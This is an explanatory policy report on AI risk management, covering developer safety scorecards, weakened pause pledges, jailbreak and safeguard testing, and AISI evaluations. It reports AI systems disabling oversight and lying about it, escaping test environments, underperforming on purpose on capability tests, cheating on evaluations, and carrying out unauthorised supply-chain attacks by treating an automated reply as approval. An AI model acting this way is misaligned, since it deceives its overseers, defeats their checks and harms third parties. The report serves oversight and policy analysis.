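# Is AI Risk Being Managed Effectively, and What Worldwide Coordination Would It Take?

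## What managing AI risk means and who does it

Managing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) means finding out what harm AI systems could do, judging how likely and severe it would be, reducing it, and deciding who is accountable for the result. The hardest risks to manage are those of severe harm (on the scale of mass deaths or worse) from *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These systems write software and answer expert-level questions in science. They also increasingly work as *agents*, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little human supervision.

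Few organisations can build frontier AI systems. A *developer*, meaning a company or institution that trains these systems, needs a great deal of *compute*, the processing power used to train or run an AI system, which specialists count in operations or chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research for governments, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. It also reports that US organisations produced nearly two thirds of the notable AI models of 2024, and Chinese organisations about a quarter. A small number of people in two countries therefore make the most important decisions about systems whose failure could hurt people everywhere.

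AI is also a *dual-use technology*, meaning it has civilian uses as well as harmful or military ones. A model that finds software flaws helps both the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them, so a government cannot simply ban the dangerous products and keep the useful ones.

### Three sources of severe harm

The most familiar source of AI risk is *deliberate misuse*, in which a person or group uses an AI system to do damage. Biological weapons are the standard example. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests had not ruled out that the models could help a novice make such a weapon. A *safeguard* is a technical or organisational measure meant to prevent an AI system from causing harm, such as a filter that blocks questions about growing a pathogen. Nobody knows exactly how much the models' help would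 matter, since an attacker would still need materials and a laboratory.

*Loss of control* means any situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it, and it can happen without an attacker. Laboratory experiments have shown elements of this on a small scale. Some models that were given a goal and told to achieve it "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Bengio and colleagues use the term only for more serious cases, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and on evidence up to December 2025 they judged that AI systems were not yet capable of causing them. The broader definition also includes less serious incidents. In 2026, for example, agents from several developers escaped their testing environments, as Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé note in *How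 can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (2026).

Another risk is *conflict between states*. An autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a human decision, could fire on a foreign patrol before any officer understood the situation. The other side would then have to guess whether someone had ordered the attack. At a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, in November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that two countries and a limited number of companies can turn AI into a weapon, as dpa-AFX reported in *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He called this "an extremely dangerous development" and repeated his demand for a ban on autonomous weapons.

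The three can overlap. An agent that escapes a test and breaks into a foreign network looks much like espionage to the network's owners. But the remedies differ. A filter that stops an amateur from learning about pathogens does not limit how a general uses his own model. AI may also do other kinds of damage, such as to employment or to people's habit of thinking for themselves, and those problems need different tools again.

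### Who can do what

Developers are closest to the risks and know the most about them. They choose the training data, and leaving out material on biological threats can keep a model from acquiring that knowledge. They run *evaluations*, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. They also decide whether to release a system and to whom. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated a *safety framework* in 2025. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. These measures address misuse and loss of control, but developers can do little about war between states beyond being careful about which armies they supply. Developers also have incentives to take too little care, because a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less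 cautious rival, and much of the harm from a bad release would fall on people who never bought the product.

Safety researchers in universities, non-profit groups and AI companies invent the tests and safeguards that everyone else relies on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists among their tasks evaluating systems, assessing loss-of-control risk, developing secure testing facilities, and finding ways to build systems that do what their designers specified. Researchers cannot make anyone use the results. Those outside the companies are also at a disadvantage because they cannot afford to train a frontier model to check a developer's claims, and the companies have internal systems more capable than any the public can use.

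An *AI security institute* is a government body that tests frontier AI systems and advises on their risks; some countries call theirs a "safety institute". Britain and Japan both have one. The British institute has measured how well two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, could carry out the steps an AI system would need to copy itself to new machines. The models did well at obtaining compute but were less consistent on the other steps. An institute gives a government its own technical judgement, so it doesn't have to rely on a company's claims. Whether the institute can demand access to a model or delay its release depends on the country's laws.

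Legislators write that law, and they can make promises legally binding. They can require evaluations and incident reports, protect employees who disclose wrongdoing, punish misuse, and decide who pays when an AI system does damage. But major legislation takes years, while the best systems improve from month to month, so a rule can become less effective in the meantime. For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Developers have since learned to improve a model's performance by using more compute when it answers a question, and Bengio and colleagues note that this may undermine such thresholds.

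Diplomats handle matters that no single legislature can control, including the conduct of other states. The strongest instrument they can produce is a *binding agreement*, which places legal obligations on its parties, unlike a declaration or a voluntary pledge. It usually needs *verification*, which means checking that the other parties comply. (Engineers use the same word for checking that a system works as specified.) Diplomats can also do plenty of more modest work without a treaty. In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation on AI Safety*, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, told Goldberg that this work includes common terminology, evaluations that different countries can compare, and openness about serious incidents and near misses. Guterres wants a multilateral framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral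 framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

### Why some risks cross borders

A trained model is a file of numbers called parameters, and anyone who has a copy of the file has the model. Some developers release *open-weight models*, AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. This helps researchers and small firms that cannot afford to train their own. But the developer cannot recall an open-weight model, and users can remove its safeguards and run it without monitoring. A law in the country of origin does little once there are copies in many other countries. Theft of an unpublished model would have the same effect.

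Attacks also cross borders. At the Bridgetown summit, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in her country and that her government needs an emergency switch, the *Berliner Zeitung* reported in *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. Barbados has no frontier developer to regulate, so it can do little through ordinary national law. Many countries are also poorly equipped to respond after an attack. High-income countries have about 500 incident response teams, compared with six in low-income countries, according to UN figures in Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*.

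One careless developer can harm everyone. If a single company releases a model that gives real help to someone making a biological weapon, the caution of all its competitors does not protect anyone from that weapon. Accidents also spread, because hospitals, banks and software firms in many countries build on the same few models and inherit the same faults. If one country tightens its rules alone, developers may move to a laxer one.

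Not every AI problem is international. A biased hiring tool used in one country is a matter for that country's courts. Bengio and colleagues point out that international coordination limits national sovereignty, leaves less room to experiment with different rules, and can require long negotiations. The case for accepting these drawbacks is strongest when harm that starts in one country affects another.

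### Four questions to ask of any measure

Announcements of AI safety measures are plentiful, and an announcement is weak evidence that anyone is safer. Four questions help to judge whether a measure is effective:

1. Does it exist?
2. Do the people it applies to follow it?
3. Does it work when someone tests it?
4. Does it cover every actor capable of causing the harm?

Once a company publishes a pledge to test models before release, the answer to the first question is yes. Something close to this happened in Paris in November 2026, when seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, backed a text supporting independent evaluations for malicious use and loss of control. The French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or sanctions, as Libnanews reported in *International security of the AI* (2026).

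Without those, it is hard to tell whether a signatory keeps its word. A company in a hurry can shorten its tests, or run them and release the model regardless of the result. Bengio and colleagues found it hard to assess how consistently developers apply their own risk practices, because there is so little incident reporting and monitoring.

Even if the company does everything it promised, its tests may miss the danger. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and in some experiments they scored lower on tests of dangerous capability when told that a high score would bring restrictions. Testing before release also doesn't protect against an agent that escapes during the test. Finally, a developer that never signed the pledge isn't bound by it and may have an equally capable model.

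Suppose ten developers can each build a model that would help a weapon-maker. Eight sign the pledge, six of those eight run proper tests, the tests catch a dangerous model half the time, and a developer always withholds a model that fails. The pledge then stops three of the ten models. That is a poor result for misuse, because a weapon-maker needs only one of the other seven, and if that one is open-weight, nobody can take it back. Partial coverage helps more with loss of control, because each developer that contains its own agents removes one place where an accident could start. The fourth question therefore matters more for some harms than for others, and a measure that fails it may still be useful.

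### The dispute over how serious the risks are

Many prominent researchers think that the risks are grave and that the world neglects them. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a commentary published in *Science* in 2024, takes this view. An earlier version, whose signatories included Maharaj, Hutter and colleagues, called for new governance measures and for shifting AI development and funding towards safety. Some industry leaders have come to agree, at least in part. In September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, called for slower development, as did Elon Musk. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta favour pressing on, Mediafax reports.

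Others consider the worst scenarios speculative and worry more about the measures proposed to prevent them. Some experts argue that AI systems will never acquire the capabilities a catastrophe would require, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues that existing laws, with modifications, can deal with the threats, and that rushed regulation is bad. He sees AI as a tool with particular uses in fields such as medicine, commerce and national security, not as a single thing to regulate. He also has little faith in self-regulation, since most of the industries where it has worked could do the public only minor harm. He quotes Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission and a critic of large technology companies, as saying that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books".

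Lind's position is persuasive where a court can reach the culprit and money can repair the damage, as with fraud or a defective product. It is less useful to Mottley and her bank, and even less so where the harm is too large for anyone to compensate. The alarmed side also has a weakness, because its evidence for risks from future capabilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues acknowledge. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for proof.

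One response is to stop trying to settle the probability of disaster first. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé distinguish risk, where one can estimate how likely and how severe a harm is, from uncertainty, where one cannot. In the approach they present for uncertainty, governments reduce society's vulnerabilities, limit how far a failure can spread, and keep the capacity to change course. A sceptic could accept much of this, but it does not settle whether governments should restrain developers, which is what the two camps disagree about most.

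Waiting for better evidence may mean waiting for a *warning shot*, an event short of global catastrophe that makes a larger danger evident to the public and to governments. Such an event might open a *policy window*, a short period when major change is possible because a recognised problem, a ready solution and political will coincide. Recognition of the problem, at least, has grown. Gill told Goldberg that 135 countries mentioned AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, up from close to 50 the year before and three in 2017.

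## How AI developers score on their safety practices

Several outside groups grade AI developers on the safety measures they publish and promise. These grades are good evidence of whether a measure exists, weaker evidence of whether the company follows it, and little evidence of whether it works.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is one of the broadest scorecards. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index about twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition, released in July, covers nine companies: five American-owned (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI), three Chinese (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai) and one French (Mistral).

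### How the AI Safety Index works

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators. An indicator is something specific that a reviewer can look for, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its models. The indicators fall into six domains:

- *Risk assessment*: the tests a company runs for dangerous capabilities, and whether outsiders check them.
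- *Current harms*: results on standard safety tests, the company's record of serious incidents, and its military work.
- *Safety frameworks*: how well the published framework identifies, measures and reduces risks, and who has authority over it.
- *Existential safety*: plans and research for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- *Governance and accountability*: the company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers.
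- *Information sharing*: openness about models, risks and incidents, and the company's stance on regulation.

Most of the evidence came from public documents and news reports. The staff also sent all nine companies a 35-question survey, and five answered: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0 points). They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Robert Trager, an Oxford specialist in international governance, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Reviewers graded only the domains they knew well, and each chose how to weight the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged their grades for each domain and then averaged the six domain scores, so existential safety, with four indicators, counts as much as information sharing, with ten.

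### The results, and the change since December 2025

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade in December 2025 | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F |
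| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded | F |

Anthropic's C+ is an average of very different grades. The company earned a B+ for information sharing and a B for governance, but only a D+ for existential safety, where no company scored higher. The reviewers found that even the three leading companies had "no explicit safety strategy" for controlling the systems they are trying to build. Those three scored above the rest because they publish relevant research and support outside researchers.

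Some reviewers also doubted the techniques that the companies rely on. One reviewer objected to relying on *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model, because "detection is not prevention" and finding a sign of deception does not stop the model from acting on it. Companies also read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but a reviewer considered this untrustworthy because the text may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

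The institute's grades are matters of judgement, but it also reports facts about the developers' practices. None of the nine developers had tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, which measures how much a model improves people's ability to cause harm. Almost none had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy.

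Of the eight companies the institute graded in both December 2025 and July, four received a lower grade in July and only Meta received a higher one. This is thin evidence of a decline. OpenAI missed a C+ by two hundredths of a point. DeepSeek's grade went from F to D and back to F within a year, which probably reflects the grading more than DeepSeek's practices. The institute also added indicators for serious incidents and military work between the two latest editions, and Trager joined the panel.

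The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that July, gave Anthropic 2.64, OpenAI 2.10, Google DeepMind 1.76, xAI 1.23 and Meta 1.06. Over the full year since, most companies' scores have risen a little and xAI's has fallen sharply. Anthropic's has hardly changed, while its models have become far more capable. Scores for existential safety have hardly changed either, and The Independent reported that no company got above a D in that category in December.

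### How far to trust the grades

The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that their official statements are true. It could not assess how much companies spend on protecting their model parameters from theft, because they rarely disclose it. The grades may therefore be too low for companies that disclose little and too high for those with well-written policies.

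The current-harms domain offers a rough way to estimate how much not publishing information affects a company's grades, because reviewers there rely more on test results and reported incidents than on what companies publish. Alibaba Cloud did not answer the survey but earned a C- for current harms, well above Meta, which did answer and got a D-. Z.ai also did much better in this domain than overall. So the low overall grades of these two Chinese companies may partly reflect what they don't publish. That explanation is less convincing for xAI and Mistral, which failed this domain too, or for DeepSeek, which got a D-.

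Chinese companies also have less reason to write voluntary policies, because binding rules already require them to register algorithms and assess security before deploying a product. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of these rules to make the comparison fairer. But no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses the risks of frontier AI, so the rules can't fully substitute for a company's own safety framework.

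The institute's own position is another reason to treat its scores with caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. One indicator gives companies credit for answering the institute's survey. Another gives credit for endorsing one of the institute's own projects, an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans at nearly everything) before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

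It is hard to know how much this affects the scores, since reviewers set their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. It probably affects how harsh the grades are more than how the companies rank. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that Russell, for example, wants developers to prove that the yearly risk of losing control is below one in a hundred million. He takes that figure from requirements for nuclear reactors. No company comes close to such a proof, so a reviewer with Russell's standard will give all of them low marks. Someone who thinks uncontrollable systems are decades away can reasonably care less about the existential-safety grades, but would still want to know that nobody had run an uplift trial.

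Mistral objected to the method for other reasons. It told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add the safety controls they need, and that it is risky for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model more closely than a closed one, but that does not explain why Mistral has no safety framework. An open-weight developer can still publish what it tests for before it releases a model's parameters, and those tests matter more because nobody can undo the release.

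### Ratings of frameworks and voluntary commitments

Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023 and that eleven other companies had followed by early 2026. Many companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to write one. Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have a framework. The other four received a little credit for signing safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference".

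The index takes its framework indicators from SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management. In a more detailed study along the same lines, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%, so much of what the researchers looked for was missing from every framework.

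A framework typically describes a dangerous capability in words rather than numbers, such as "significant" help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. Staff must then decide whether a test result meets that description, possibly days before a planned launch. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that thresholds are rarely quantitative, so outsiders can't tell what evidence would oblige a company to act. They also criticised the lines of authority. OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and xAI has no procedure that links crossing one of its thresholds to a decision about release.

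In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on eight commitments they had made to the US government. Fifteen of the companies made the commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments covered matters such as outside testing, security and the labelling of AI-generated content. Using a detailed rubric, the researchers gave points for conduct that a company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model parameters from theft was 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero.

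OpenAI's 83% is compatible with its C in the index because the two scores measure different things. The White House commitments were fairly modest, and a company could keep nearly all of them without having any plan for controlling a system more capable than its staff. The zeros for security could mean either that eleven companies protect their models badly or that they withhold details of their security to avoid helping thieves.

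### How pledges to pause became weaker

The most demanding promise in the early frameworks was to stop if safeguards fell behind. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned such pledges, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's change is the easiest to follow because the company published its old and new conditions and explained its reasons.

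Anthropic's old policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each level required. If its models were about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original text quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The main rule applied regardless of what competitors were doing.

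Williams and Freund found an exception in a footnote, though. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version, in October 2024, was much broader and allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. The pledge was therefore conditional well before 2026, although many people read it as firm and Anthropic did not correct them.

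The rewritten policy took effect on 24 February 2026. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the commitments to delay apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Suppose that Anthropic has built such a model and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. What it has promised then depends on its competitors:

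- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, Anthropic will delay, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.
- If a competitor is close behind and careless, Anthropic has made no commitment to delay.

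The last case, a race between developers, is the one that people who worry about AI risk tend to expect. Anthropic has since softened the text a little. In April 2026 it added that it may consider pausing in situations the commitments do not cover, and the wording in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* is that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. This leaves the decision to the company, and an outsider could not show that Anthropic had broken this commitment.

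Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Governments had also done less than the company had hoped, and some safeguards it expected to need were more than any single company could provide. It cited the research organisation RAND, which considers it currently impossible to secure a model against the most capable state attackers and thinks that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

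The policy's main argument is about collective action. If a careful developer stops and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, the careful one loses its ability to do safety research, and the world may end up less safe. This argument is serious, but it is stronger for misuse than for loss of control, where one developer's caution helps even if its competitors are careless. Pausing would still make things worse only if Anthropic's continued presence at the frontier reduces the risk by more than its own models add to it. Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing that it does, though the belief could still be true.

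Opinions of the change differ. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. One of the index's reviewers judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Williams and Freund were also critical at first, mainly because they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A real pause would have shown governments that a leading company considered the danger serious, and Williams and Freund doubt that a written admission of high risk would get the same reaction.

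They became more positive after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and honoured it, but it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the pledge and later used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate the risk of its own models. Dropping the pledge openly seemed better to them than keeping one that the company was unlikely to follow. They also note that Anthropic did not remove any existing safeguards, and that it now publishes an overall risk assessment of its models every three to six months, including some models that only its own staff use.

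This defence is reasonable on the question of honesty. It also implies that outsiders should not have relied on the original promise, and there is little reason to think similar promises from other developers were any firmer.

### What documents cannot show about conduct

A company's practice can be better or worse than its written policy. Meta's whistleblowing policy is reasonable on paper, but the index's reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that forbids a former employee from criticising it. OpenAI has outside experts test its models, but according to its survey answers, the testing finished only after the models had been widely used inside the company. That was too late to prevent any harm a model might have caused from within the company's network during that period.

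Anthropic, by contrast, paused the general release of new advanced models in late November 2026, nine months after dropping its pledge, and delayed early training of its next one by six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay proactive and not a response to a particular danger. A prediction of the company's behaviour based on the text of its policy would probably have been wrong.

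When a company reports on its own conduct, outsiders often have to take its word for it. Anthropic now sets itself public but non-binding safety goals. One was to get better at finding ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. That is encouraging, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result. Its policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Since April, a trust that oversees the company alongside its board has been able to request a review in other cases.

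Public evidence may also be getting scarcer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, found that frontier developers are disclosing less and that independent testing does not always confirm what they report.

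## What tests of safeguards have shown

A company's safeguards may fail under attack even if the company publishes a good policy and follows it. Outsiders can test safeguards more easily than they can check a company's conduct, because they can attack a model themselves and count how often they succeed.

The broadest review of the evidence is the International AI Safety Report, which governments initiated at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and more than 100 experts guided the 2026 edition. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel. The report's list of these countries includes China but not the United States. The panel commented on drafts, as did civil society groups and developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but the writers had the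 final say. The report makes no policy recommendations.

*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) concluded that safeguards can reduce particular vulnerabilities, but that their overall effectiveness "remains uncertain". Researchers have few shared measures of how well safeguards work in real use, and models change so quickly that it is hard to collect systematic data. The 2026 edition reached much the same conclusion.

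### How well the safeguards resist attack

Since every safeguard has gaps, developers use several at once, a strategy called *defence-in-depth*. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, add filters that check what users ask and what the model answers, and monitor how people use it after release. If each of three layers missed one attack in ten, and their failures were unrelated, one attack in a thousand would get past all three. But the failures are often related, because an attacker can study the layers and design one attack that gets past them all.

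Developers' own figures show slow progress. In 2025, attackers given ten attempts at a newly released model succeeded about half the time, somewhat less often than before. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, about one in fifteen would work, and an attacker who made fifty would almost always succeed at least once. It therefore matters a great deal whether the developer notices the early failed attempts and closes the account.

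Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It measures how long its experts take to find a *universal jailbreak*, a general way round a model's safety rules. That time rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. This is an improvement, but every system AISI tested could still be bypassed in some way. A few hours of expert work might deter an amateur but not a determined group. Attackers may need less expert time in future, because in February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems.

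### Why hosted models are easier to protect

Most of these protections depend on the developer keeping the model on computers it controls. Users of a *hosted* model send it requests over the internet and never get a copy of its parameters. The developer can filter every request, suspend suspicious accounts and fix a newly discovered weakness for all users at once.

The developer of an open-weight model can rely only on safeguards built into its parameters, and users can train the model further until it stops refusing. Researchers have tried *unlearning*, training that suppresses dangerous knowledge, but others have reversed it with very little extra training. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to work better. In October 2026, AISI found this method effective and selective in open-weight protein models, though the effect may not last if someone trains the model further.

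A developer can also test how dangerous an open-weight model becomes once its safeguards are gone. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI did this with the two open-weight models it released in August 2025 and reported that even versions it had trained for harmful purposes did not reach its thresholds for high capability. The result depends on the models' limited abilities as well as their safeguards, so it may not hold for a more capable release.

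In 2026 AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A good safeguard on a hosted model may therefore delay a determined misuser by only a few months. The delay is still valuable if software companies use it to fix the flaws an attacker would exploit.

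### What models do with safeguards switched off

Some tests deliberately leave out the safeguards to measure what harm a model could or would do if its protections failed.

In September 2026 AISI published a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, conducted before the model's public release. Astra worked on a simulated security exercise without the filters that normally block harmful hacking. In 29.2% of runs it completed a *supply-chain attack* on software outside the permitted scope, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Such an attack tampers with software, and the damage can spread to everyone who installs it. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none.

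Even after AISI told Astra more clearly to attack nothing except the local systems on its list, the model still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, which neither older model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

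OpenAI reached a more favourable conclusion from its own tests, describing Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Its evidence includes a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent, Codex. Both findings could be true, because a model may behave better in ordinary work and worse in the unusual case where an attack would help it finish the job. A more skilful model will also complete more of the attacks it starts. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though, because AISI found a higher rate of unsanctioned attack activity in general.

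The main weakness of the AISI test is that Astra may have noticed signs that it was in a simulation. It might then have attacked more freely because nothing was at stake, or behaved better because it suspected a test. AISI thinks the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation. Agents have taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including during an AISI exercise of 122 runs.

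This problem affects most tests of how models behave. In April 2026 AISI placed an agent in an isolated environment to see what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators. In July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Developers can look for such behaviour in a model's written reasoning, but if they also use that reasoning to train the model, it may learn to hide the suspicious steps and still misbehave.

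Tests of skill are more reliable in one respect, because a model can't fake a successful network break-in, although it can pretend to be incompetent. In December 2026 AISI reported that Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol had failed every time. The newer model typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

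AISI had again disabled the safeguards. No human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The test therefore doesn't show that these models can reliably break into a well-guarded company. But an attack this cheap would be worth trying many times, so the safeguards that AISI turned off matter a great deal.

### AI help for novices in a biology laboratory

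For biological weapons, the important question is how much a model would help a person who lacks the necessary skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this. In the trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model how someone would make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters. Participants had no human guidance, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

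Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference much too small to be meaningful. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, and more of them reached nearly every intermediate step. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62.

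Models had already outperformed experts on written biology tests, but participants often failed to get accurate answers from the models, particularly about which DNA fragments to use. The tests therefore probably overstated how useful they would be to a beginner. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial cannot show that AI gives no dangerous help. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few finished that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. The models also date from mid-2025, and someone more practised at using AI might have got more out of them. But participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would.

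More worrying evidence came in December 2025, when the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced, based on AISI's research, that AI was already helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they couldn't do before. A trial with current models would help settle the matter, but no company in the Future of Life Institute's index had run one.

### Using AI to do safety research

Researchers may be able to improve safeguards faster if AI systems do some of the work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. They chose ten *alignment failures*, which are ways a model departs from the behaviour its developers intend. Examples include deception and *sycophancy*, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

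For each failure, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, described it in writing before seeing any results, and then trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the trained model on several safety tests and rejected it if its general abilities had clearly declined. The agents could see one another's scores but not the test questions. The researchers also kept one test hidden to check that improvements weren't just tricks for scoring well on the others.

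The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten failures. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. This is good evidence that the agents found methods that work, at least on failures that people already know how to measure.

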